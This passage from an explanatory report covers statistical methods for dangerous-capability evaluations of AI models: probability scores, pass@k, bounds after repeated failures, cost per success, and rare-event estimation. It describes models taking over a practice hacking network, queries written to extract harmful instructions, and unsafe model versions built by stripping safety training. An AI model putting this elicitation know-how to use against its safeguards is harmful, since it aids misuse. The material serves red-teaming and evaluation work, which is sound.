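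This also means that the most predictable score doesn't quite measure the ability to answer the question. For example, the larger model may have learned that the answer should be the name of a chemical without learning which one. That would make both options more likely and improve the log score over all possible text, even though the model had become worse at telling the options apart. The scores that include the wrong options are harder to predict, but they are more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can choose the right reagent.

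Accuracy depends more than the Brier score or the log score on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the case of a model that assigns 0.4 to the correct option out of four. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, it answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The log score is 0.92 in both cases, while the Brier score is 0.48 in the first and 0.72 in the second.

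Averaging over many questions may not help. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability between wrong options need not cancel out, because their effect on accuracy depends on whether either option was a serious rival to the correct one. They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. No one knows whether these can be predicted well enough. The study covered only multiple-choice tests and fairly small models, and it measured correlations in existing results without forecasting the scores of held-out models.

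### Likelihood as an early warning

More recent work has tested whether the probability of a correct answer, or its likelihood, can stand in for a direct test of ability. One benefit is that it is less noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared ordinary scores with bits per byte, which is the base-2 log score of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each measure, the paper reported how far it separated better models from worse ones, relative to random variation in the scores. Switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. It also reduced the error in predicting larger models' results on 73% of benchmarks.

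Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that likelihood can be an unnecessary detour. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. A common forecasting method uses computing power to predict likelihood, then likelihood to predict accuracy. They compared it with a direct formula,

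−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted so that guessing counts as zero on multiple-choice tests), *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. When they used the results of smaller models to predict those of larger ones, the direct formula was off by about 2% on average. The two-stage methods were off by more than 6%, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second.

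Krajewski and colleagues also found that likelihood, loss and the Brier score all tracked accuracy closely. This seems to conflict with the 2024 results, but the two studies measured different things. Krajewski and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks and trained all their models in much the same way, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single questions and at model families with different training data. The probabilities a model assigns to wrong options may interfere less with benchmark averages than the 2024 paper suggests, at least when a developer compares models trained in similar ways.

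The direct formula has a serious weakness for dangerous capability evaluations. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that scored at least five percentage points above guessing, because lower scores were too erratic. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Evaluators most need a warning when every model so far has scored close to zero. In that range there is no accuracy trend to extend, but they can still measure likelihood.

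*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) shows how early such a warning can come. Billa trained very small models on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and tested them at frequent intervals. The log-probability of the correct answers reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. Accuracy at that midpoint was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa concludes that the rise in log-probability does not count as acquiring the ability, since the models still failed nearly every time. The rise did predict later success, though, because almost all the models went on to learn almost all the tasks. The experiment can't show how often the signal would be a false alarm, since Billa trained the models on these tasks.

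A general measure of a model's loss is much less informative than the likelihood the model assigns to the answers on a particular test. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), researchers used training loss to predict whether partly trained models would solve given tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.58, while those of a small network that read the models' internal activity scored 0.79.

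In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to problems that require a long chain of reasoning. They had models read worked solutions and recorded how well each model predicted every token. Their ten measurements included the log score, the model's uncertainty and whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses. Combining these with eight ways of weighting the tokens produced 80 indicators.

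The researchers then used some benchmarks to learn how to combine the indicators, and tested the combination on others. Its ranking of 18 models on hard reasoning problems had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual ranking, compared with 0.54 for the best single indicator and 0.36 for loss on general web text. In a separate test on one model, indicators from the first 80,000 training steps predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computing power. But on five of the ten benchmarks, one of the older methods did better.

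The method could suit dangerous capability evaluations, because expert solutions exist for many hacking tasks that no model can yet complete. A model that fails such a task might still predict most of the expert's steps. But Patel and colleagues did not test the method on agents, and no single indicator worked best everywhere. Following a solution is also different from finding one. When a model reads an expert's attack, the text before each token it predicts is already correct, so the indicators can't show whether the model could recover from its own mistakes.

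The choice of score also matters once models are highly accurate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same small error rate can look negligible or important depending on the scale. A model with 99.9% accuracy makes a tenth as many errors as one with 99% accuracy, even though their scores differ by less than one percentage point. This difference matters a great deal in long tasks where every step has to succeed.

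Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a score has an upper limit, the gap between the best-funded developers and those with a fixed budget must eventually close, provided that both keep benefiting from better hardware and methods. The gap can persist on a scale that counts factors of ten in the error rate. These results call for different policies, because a closing gap suggests that dangerous abilities will spread widely, while a persistent one suggests that the strongest abilities will remain with a few developers.

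### Limits of probability scores

A strictly proper score encourages forecasters to report what they believe, even if they know little. Gneiting and Raftery separate two qualities of a good forecast, calibration and sharpness. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and sharp if their probabilities are far from an even split. A model that always gives four options 25% each can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject.

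Better calibration can therefore look like greater ability. Suppose a model picks the right answer on 60% of two-option questions but always assigns a probability of 99% to the answer it picks. Its Brier score is 0.78. If its developer adjusts the model to assign 60% instead, the score improves to 0.48, although the model picks the same answers. Anyone comparing two models should first correct their confidence levels on a separate set of questions, or at least report accuracy alongside the probability scores. A change in how readily a model says yes can have a similar effect, which signal detection theory addresses.

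A model's confidence in its own answers is also an unreliable guide to whether they are right. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the probability models assigned to their answers with whether those answers were correct on six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, more probable answers were much more often correct. On other benchmarks the relationship was weaker or reversed. It was generally stronger where models were more accurate, so confidence is least informative on tasks that models mostly fail. Confidence also differs from the likelihood a model assigns to a known correct answer, and evaluators shouldn't substitute one for the other.

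Many dangerous tasks have no single correct answer whose likelihood an evaluator could measure. Two working exploits for the same software flaw may share hardly any text. A model could give the reference exploit a tiny probability because it would solve the problem another way, or a high probability because it saw that exploit in training. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which likelihood to use for programming tasks, where the test is whether the code runs. The MBPP results show that the likelihood of a reference solution can still be useful for short programs. Likelihood is much harder to use for an agent that issues hundreds of commands, because the agent's later commands depend on how the network responds to earlier ones.

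When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write first, so evaluators have to sample several chains of reasoning and average over them. Suppose that after five different chains, the probability of the correct answer is 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is 0.588, which gives a log score of 0.53. Averaging the five chains' log scores instead gives 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.18 and greatly understates how often the model would answer correctly.

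In this example, the model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer by the end of each chain, so the average probability of the right answer is close to the share of chains that reach it. Evaluators could have learned almost as much by counting correct answers. If only one chain in 1,000 succeeds, they will probably need thousands of samples to see it, so using probabilities largely loses its main advantage, which is revealing rare successes with few samples.

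A more practical obstacle is access to the probabilities. Developers can read all of a model's probabilities, and so can anyone who downloads a model's weights. Outside evaluators who test a closed model through its public interface may receive only text, or the probabilities of a few leading tokens. The method from Patel and colleagues needs only a written solution from the expert, but it also needs the tested model's probabilities. An outside institute would have to negotiate for them, or ask the developer to run the calculation and trust the result.

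### Scoring the evaluators' own forecasts

Proper scoring rules can also grade the forecasts of people who run evaluations. AISI's chief executive expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer than it did, but nobody can score an expectation without a probability and a date. If, before testing each new model, evaluators stated how likely it was to cross a given capability threshold, they would build a record of how good their judgment was.

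Brier tried his method on ten forecasts of rain. It rained three times, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Someone who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster showed some skill in telling wet periods from dry ones.

Suppose two teams forecast whether each of five successive models will cross a threshold. Team X raises its estimate gradually. Team Y is sure that each model will fall short until one crosses, and then sure that the next one will cross too.

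| | Crossed? | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | no | 5% | 1% |
| Model 2 | no | 10% | 1% |
| Model 3 | no | 30% | 1% |
| Model 4 | yes | 60% | 1% |
| Model 5 | yes | 90% | 99% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Average log score | | 0.23 | 0.93 |

Team X leaned the right way on five models and Team Y on four, a small difference. Their probability scores differ much more, because Team Y was almost certain about the one model it got wrong. A forecaster who gave every model a 40% chance of crossing, the rate at which these models crossed, would have a Brier score of 0.48 and a log score of 0.67. Team Y did better than this forecaster on the Brier score but worse on the log score.

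Which comparison to trust depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score for yes/no forecasts in effect averages over many possible decision-makers, who differ in how much worse they consider one kind of mistake than the other. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the log score gives more weight to those who consider one kind far worse. If failing to prepare for a dangerous model would do much more harm than preparing too early, the log score is probably the better choice. It needs some care, though, because a team that gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, and later successes can't make up for it.

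Five forecasts are too few to judge anyone's skill. Without Model 4, Team Y would have the better score. Evaluators could build a longer record by also forecasting smaller events, such as whether a model will pass each task in a suite. They should compare teams only on the same models, because Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores from different sets of events partly reflect how predictable those events were.

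Someone also has to decide whether the model crossed the threshold, preferably a person who made no forecast. The answer can be unclear. For example, OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, and later decided that Astra had reached it. A team forecasting whether Astra would reach that level would have needed to agree beforehand whether the first statement was enough to count as a crossing.

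## Counting rare successes over many attempts

Evaluators who can't see a model's probabilities can still run the model many times and count its successes. Depending on how they summarize that count, the same runs can make the model look almost incapable or almost certain to succeed.

### At least one success, or all of them

The most common summary is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

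pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Its counterpart is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*ᵏ. The same formula gives the probability of completing a long task with *k* steps, where *p* is the chance of success at each step. The two measures give very different impressions of the same model.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | All 10 succeed |
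|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost never |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost never |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

A company that lets a model pay its invoices needs it to get every one right, but someone using a model to break into a company may need only one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time is therefore useless for paying invoices but could be dangerous when used by an attacker who keeps trying.

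Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate it from *c* successes in *n* runs. The obvious method is to put *c*/*n* into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this is biased. The result is too low on average, because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a curve, and random errors in *c*/*n* raise the estimated chance of total failure more than they lower it. They used a different estimator:

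pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice network in three of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, which gives a pass@5 of 92%. The obvious method gives 83%. For Kimi K3, with one takeover in ten runs, the better estimator gives 50% and the obvious method gives 41%. The better estimator is right on average, but any single estimate from ten runs is very uncertain. It also can't be used when *k* is larger than *n*.

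Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. They also found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are, depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from many.

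### Why averages over tasks mislead

Success rates differ between tasks, so an average rate can't simply go into the formulas. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 real software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every problem had had the same 34.4% success rate, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, so retries helped less than the formulas suggest, and its results were more consistent.

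Attempts at the same task may not be independent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. They found that the chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts departed systematically from *p*ᵏ, the value expected if attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*. Scores from single runs can also be unreliable. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated an identical test ten times, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, which is as large as many of the improvements that developers announce.

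The gap between ability and consistency remains in the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% under a lenient measure that required only one success within a family. They averaged 85.8% under a strict measure that required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

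Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They want developers to measure this "floor" because customers depend on it. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a model's best performance usually matters more, because a model that fails absurdly on one try in ten can still do harm on the other nine.

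### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails every one of *n* attempts. The estimate *c*/*n* is zero, but the true success rate may not be. A standard upper bound is the highest rate at which *n* failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *u*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
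|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts on The Last Ones, but judging by takeovers alone, its true success rate could still be 26%, close to the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get all three of the takeovers in their 20 combined runs about one time in ten. The evidence that Mythos Preview is better comes partly from the number of steps each model completed.

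Even a model that rarely succeeds is likely to succeed at least once over enough attempts. With a true success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. After *n* straight failures, if the true rate is at the upper bound, *n* more attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. An evaluator who has seen 100 failures therefore can't confidently rule out that an attacker would succeed with another 100 attempts. To show that an attacker's chance is small, the evaluator has to make many more attempts than the attacker would. For example, showing that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5% requires about 5,800 straight failures.

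The bound applies only to what the evaluators tested. If they spread 100 failed attempts over 20 tasks, the average success rate is probably below 3%, but with five attempts per task, the bound for any single task is 45%. A different prompt or better tools could also change the rate. The same calculation gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 takeovers in 12 runs on Zero Energy put its success rate in that set-up at 78% or higher, with the same confidence.

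*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single attempt can miss. It tested five small, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, first sampling one answer per request and then 10,000.

| Model | Harmful answer on one try | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
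| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures mostly reflect whether a model will comply rather than whether it can, but the same statistics apply to ability. Two of the models looked equally safe on a single try but differed by ten percentage points after many tries.

### The price of a success

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what an attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, or equivalently

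expected cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

Irregular tested a leading model on two of its hacking challenges. On one, which involved a misused encryption scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. The other required the model to move between machines and exploit a known flaw. The model succeeded in 4.16% of those runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. It succeeded more often on the second challenge, but each success cost more than four times as much. Irregular argues that at such prices evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved.

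The cost also helps evaluators choose a realistic *k*. With $1,000, an attacker could afford 262 attempts at the encryption challenge, with a 99% chance of at least one success, but only 24 attempts at the other challenge, with a chance of about 64%. An attacker who budgets only for the average cost per success may still fail, because the number of attempts needed varies widely. For the encryption challenge, spending that average of $224 gives only about a 63% chance of success, and a 95% chance requires about $670.

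Attackers might also pay less than the evaluators did. Successful runs on the more expensive challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit. If an attacker could stop every run at $10 without losing any successes, the cost per success would fall to about $240 or less.

This measure suits attackers who have little money, many possible targets and little to fear from failure. A criminal group that tries thousands of companies doesn't mind if most attempts fail, so cost may be its main obstacle. When a government agency attacks one well-guarded system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off that route or cause a diplomatic crisis. Irregular accepts that the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more in such cases.

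The attacker must also be able to recognize a success, and the cost per success should include the cost of checking every attempt. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works. If each attempt at the encryption challenge instead needed a $1,000 laboratory test, the cost per success would rise from $224 to about $59,000.

Prices change quickly, so Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens as well as dollars. The cost per success is also very uncertain when there are few successes. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the count, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

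When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2. The upper bound from the previous section implies that the success rate is probably below 3/*n* when *n* is large, so the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests that each success would cost more than roughly $3,300 on average, and many criminal groups could afford $3,300. Irregular also describes a complete lack of success as a likely limit of the model's ability, which is reasonable only if the evaluators spent far more than a plausible attacker would.

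### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Developers can't run a test as often as the public will use a model, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate. Some methods predict what happens when many people ask different questions, and others predict what happens when someone tries the same task many times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach with different questions. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries intended to extract instructions from versions of Claude. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the harmful output. In most of their tests, that output was a specific sentence, whose probability they could calculate without sampling.

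Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q* tends to fall as a power of *n*, where *Q* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* queries. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolated it to more queries. For example, if the highest probability is 0.03% among 100 queries (−ln *Q* = 8) and 1.8% among 1,000 (−ln *Q* = 4), each tenfold increase in queries halves −ln *Q*. The highest probability should then be 14% among 10,000 queries and 37% among 100,000.

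Forecasts of the result for 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse tests. In tests of the worst query, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

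A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the forecasts depend on which ten queries happen to score highest in the small test. They are also based on the assumption that future queries will resemble those in the test. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test that. The method probably predicts accidents and casual misuse better than it predicts what a determined expert will achieve.

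In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict pass@k for *k* up to 1,000 from roughly one to 100 attempts per problem. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests.

The usual method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k* and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues found that it often predicted impossible pass rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and a trend at small *k* may not last. They instead estimated how success rates vary between problems, using a flexible family of curves called beta distributions, and then averaged:

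pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the fitted distribution

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, for instance, the expected share of problems solved at least once in *k* independent attempts is *k*/(*k* + 1). With ten attempts, a model would solve 91% of the problems, whereas applying the 50% average rate to every problem would give 99.9%.

They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest problems determine the results at large *k*. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods across the models and datasets, and for some models the squared error was less than a tenth as large.

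Hard problems are difficult to distinguish from impossible ones, though. In one simulation, half the problems were impossible and the model solved each of the others on 30% of attempts. Spreading attempts evenly made the forecast too high, because the method allowed for eventual success on the impossible problems. Concentrating attempts on those impossible problems corrected the forecast faster. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its failures. The records stopped at 10,000 attempts, so nobody could check predictions about success rates much below one in 10,000.

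### Making rare events common

Another approach is to change the sampling so that the rare event happens more often, and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the internal activity of a model to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, sampled from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

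The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The original model's rate is then 0.20/2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from each model, an evaluator would see about 100 harmful answers from the unsafe version and probably none from the original.

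In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. They tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They also found that rewording a request could change the result by several orders of magnitude. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Qwen2.5's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in general use.

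The method fails when the unsafe version rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the original could give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weights on those answers can become extremely large. For example, the original might give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and half of those answers might be of a kind that the unsafe version produces only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version will almost certainly contain none of that kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one turns up, its weight of 5 pushes the estimate to about 100 times the true rate.

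Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version of it modified not to refuse. They measured how often different blends complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the original model. If compliance is 10% when the original makes up 60% of the blend and 1% when it makes up 80%, a straight line on a log scale gives 0.1% for the original alone. On requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, the method distinguished those that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The straight-line trend has been observed only for this pair of models and may not hold for others.

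Both methods need a similar model that often does what the original rarely does. For tests of whether a model will refuse, developers can usually make one by weakening the original's safety training. Making one is much harder for tests of whether a model can find a new software flaw, because removing refusals doesn't add missing skill. A version trained on similar attacks might work, but it could find flaws in different ways from the original, and importance sampling fails in that case.

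Splitting methods don't need a second model of this kind. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one that breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones:

*P*(event) = *P*(level 1) × *P*(level 2, given level 1) × … × *P*(event, given the last level)

An event with a chance of one in 10,000 might be split into four levels, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. The algorithm discards the samples that fall short at each level and continues from copies of the rest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished answers. The method samples only from the original model, but it uses the model's internal activity to keep shifting effort toward the unfinished answers that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. On safety-related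 tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

This approach might suit hacking agents, since evaluators could save the state of a practice network whenever an agent gets unusually far and restart several runs from there. They would need a good way to tell which unfinished attacks are promising. If success depends on an early choice that looks unremarkable, the algorithm may discard runs that would have succeeded.

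### Does everything pass with enough attempts?

One objection to pass@k is that on some tests, any model will pass if it can try often enough. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses give a 63% chance. Pass@k is a poor measure for such questions, and evaluators should use accuracy or probability scores instead.

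Most hacking tasks can't be solved by guessing. If the flag is a random string of 20 letters and digits, no realistic number of guesses will find it, so a model that submits it once in 1,000 runs has almost certainly done something skillful, unless it cheated. Evaluators can check whether a task requires skill by giving a much weaker model the same number of attempts. If the weaker model does equally well, success depends more on persistence than on ability, and the stronger model adds little to the danger.

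A correct answer among many wrong ones is useful only to someone who can identify it. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score of a model whose best attempt is picked by an oracle who already knows how to test the answers. Given 100 attempts at each problem, an improved version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead chose one attempt per problem without testing it, by taking the one the model gave the highest average probability per token, only 44.5% of the choices worked.

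A check that sometimes approves faulty answers can still leave the user with many failed attempts. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's laboratory protocols would work, and a quick computer test approves every working protocol but also 1% of the faulty ones. Only about 9% of the approved protocols would work, so the user would have to try about 11 of them in the laboratory, on average, to find one that works. That is far fewer than the 1,000 needed without the test, but each trial may take weeks and require materials that attract attention.

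Failed attempts can also end the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a chance *d* of alerting defenders who then block the attacker for good, the chance of eventually succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With no risk of detection, a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually, however small *p* is. If *d* is 10%, a model with a 2% success rate gives the attacker only a 17% chance of succeeding, while one with a 30% success rate gives an 81% chance. Reliability therefore matters for misuse too when there is a single well-monitored target. An attacker who needs to succeed against only one of ten such targets, and can try each separately, has an 84% chance even with the weaker model.

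## Partial credit for steps in a long task

Evaluators can divide a long task into milestones, which are intermediate steps they can check, such as recovering a password or taking control of a server. Scoring these milestones preserves some of the information that pass/fail scoring discards.

They can then add up the milestones an agent completed and report the total as a progress score. Alternatively, they can measure the success rate at each milestone separately and multiply the rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. These calculations can give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose an attack has four milestones in a fixed order, and an agent that reaches them passes them 90%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. On average, the number of milestones it completes per attempt is

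0.9 + (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 2.0

so its progress score is 50%. Its chance of completing the attack is the last term alone, 3.6%.

A progress score summarizes runs that evaluators have already seen. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps requires more assumptions, because it estimates the chance of completing the whole task, which evaluators may never have seen a model do.

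### Adding up completed steps

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a hacking test named DeepRed from ten practice machines with published solutions. They turned each solution into a list of yes/no checkpoints, such as identifying a service or getting a first foothold on the machine. Ten models each attempted every machine three times, with up to 60 steps per attempt. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest completed 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag on any of these machines, so pass/fail scoring might not have separated the models. The researchers left out expensive models, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest agents.

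*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) applied partial credit to ordinary computer work, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across several programs. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The grader checks the final state of the computer against all the checkpoints, so an agent can complete them in any order.

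Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 long tasks to complete by typing commands. Their progress score is a weighted average,

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *r* is the score on each subtask, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the subtask's weight. An agent can earn part of the credit for a subtask, for example by reproducing a measurement with a small error.

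Only 50 of the 782 runs scored at least 0.95, the study's threshold for a pass. Another 241 scored below 0.05. The remaining 491, or 63%, made some progress that pass/fail scoring would have ignored. Ten of the 17 models never passed a task, but their progress scores differed. For example, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10.

The table compares progress with full completion on the same runs, and adds the results from AISI's practice network.

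| Test | Model | Average progress | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work | Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 21% |
| Computer work | GPT-5.5 | 50% | 13% |
| Computer work | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 8% |
| Terminal tasks | Grok 4.5 | 51% | 20% |
| Terminal tasks | Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 0% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 69% | 30% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 0% |

A progress score of about 50% corresponded to completion rates of 0%, 13% and 20% on different tests, so evaluators can't convert one into the other without knowing the test. The two measures can also rank models differently within a single test. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between them, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

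Progress scores can also hide improvement. On the computer tasks, Opus 4.8's progress score was only about 10% higher than GPT-5.5's, but it completed over 50% more tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 could take several actions per step instead of one, its completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2% while its progress score stayed at 49%. That increase is only about five tasks and may be due to chance, but it shows why evaluators should publish both scores.

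The gap between progress and completion is widest on long tasks, as the formula for independent steps implies. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although progress scores on the longest tasks stayed high.

The most interesting runs in a dangerous capability evaluation may be those that almost succeed. Li and colleagues counted 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as passed. In one of them, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.89 on a task that involved writing an exploit. A skilled person might be able to fix such an exploit quickly, or the missing part might have been the only hard one. We can't tell which from the score alone.

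### When progress scores mislead

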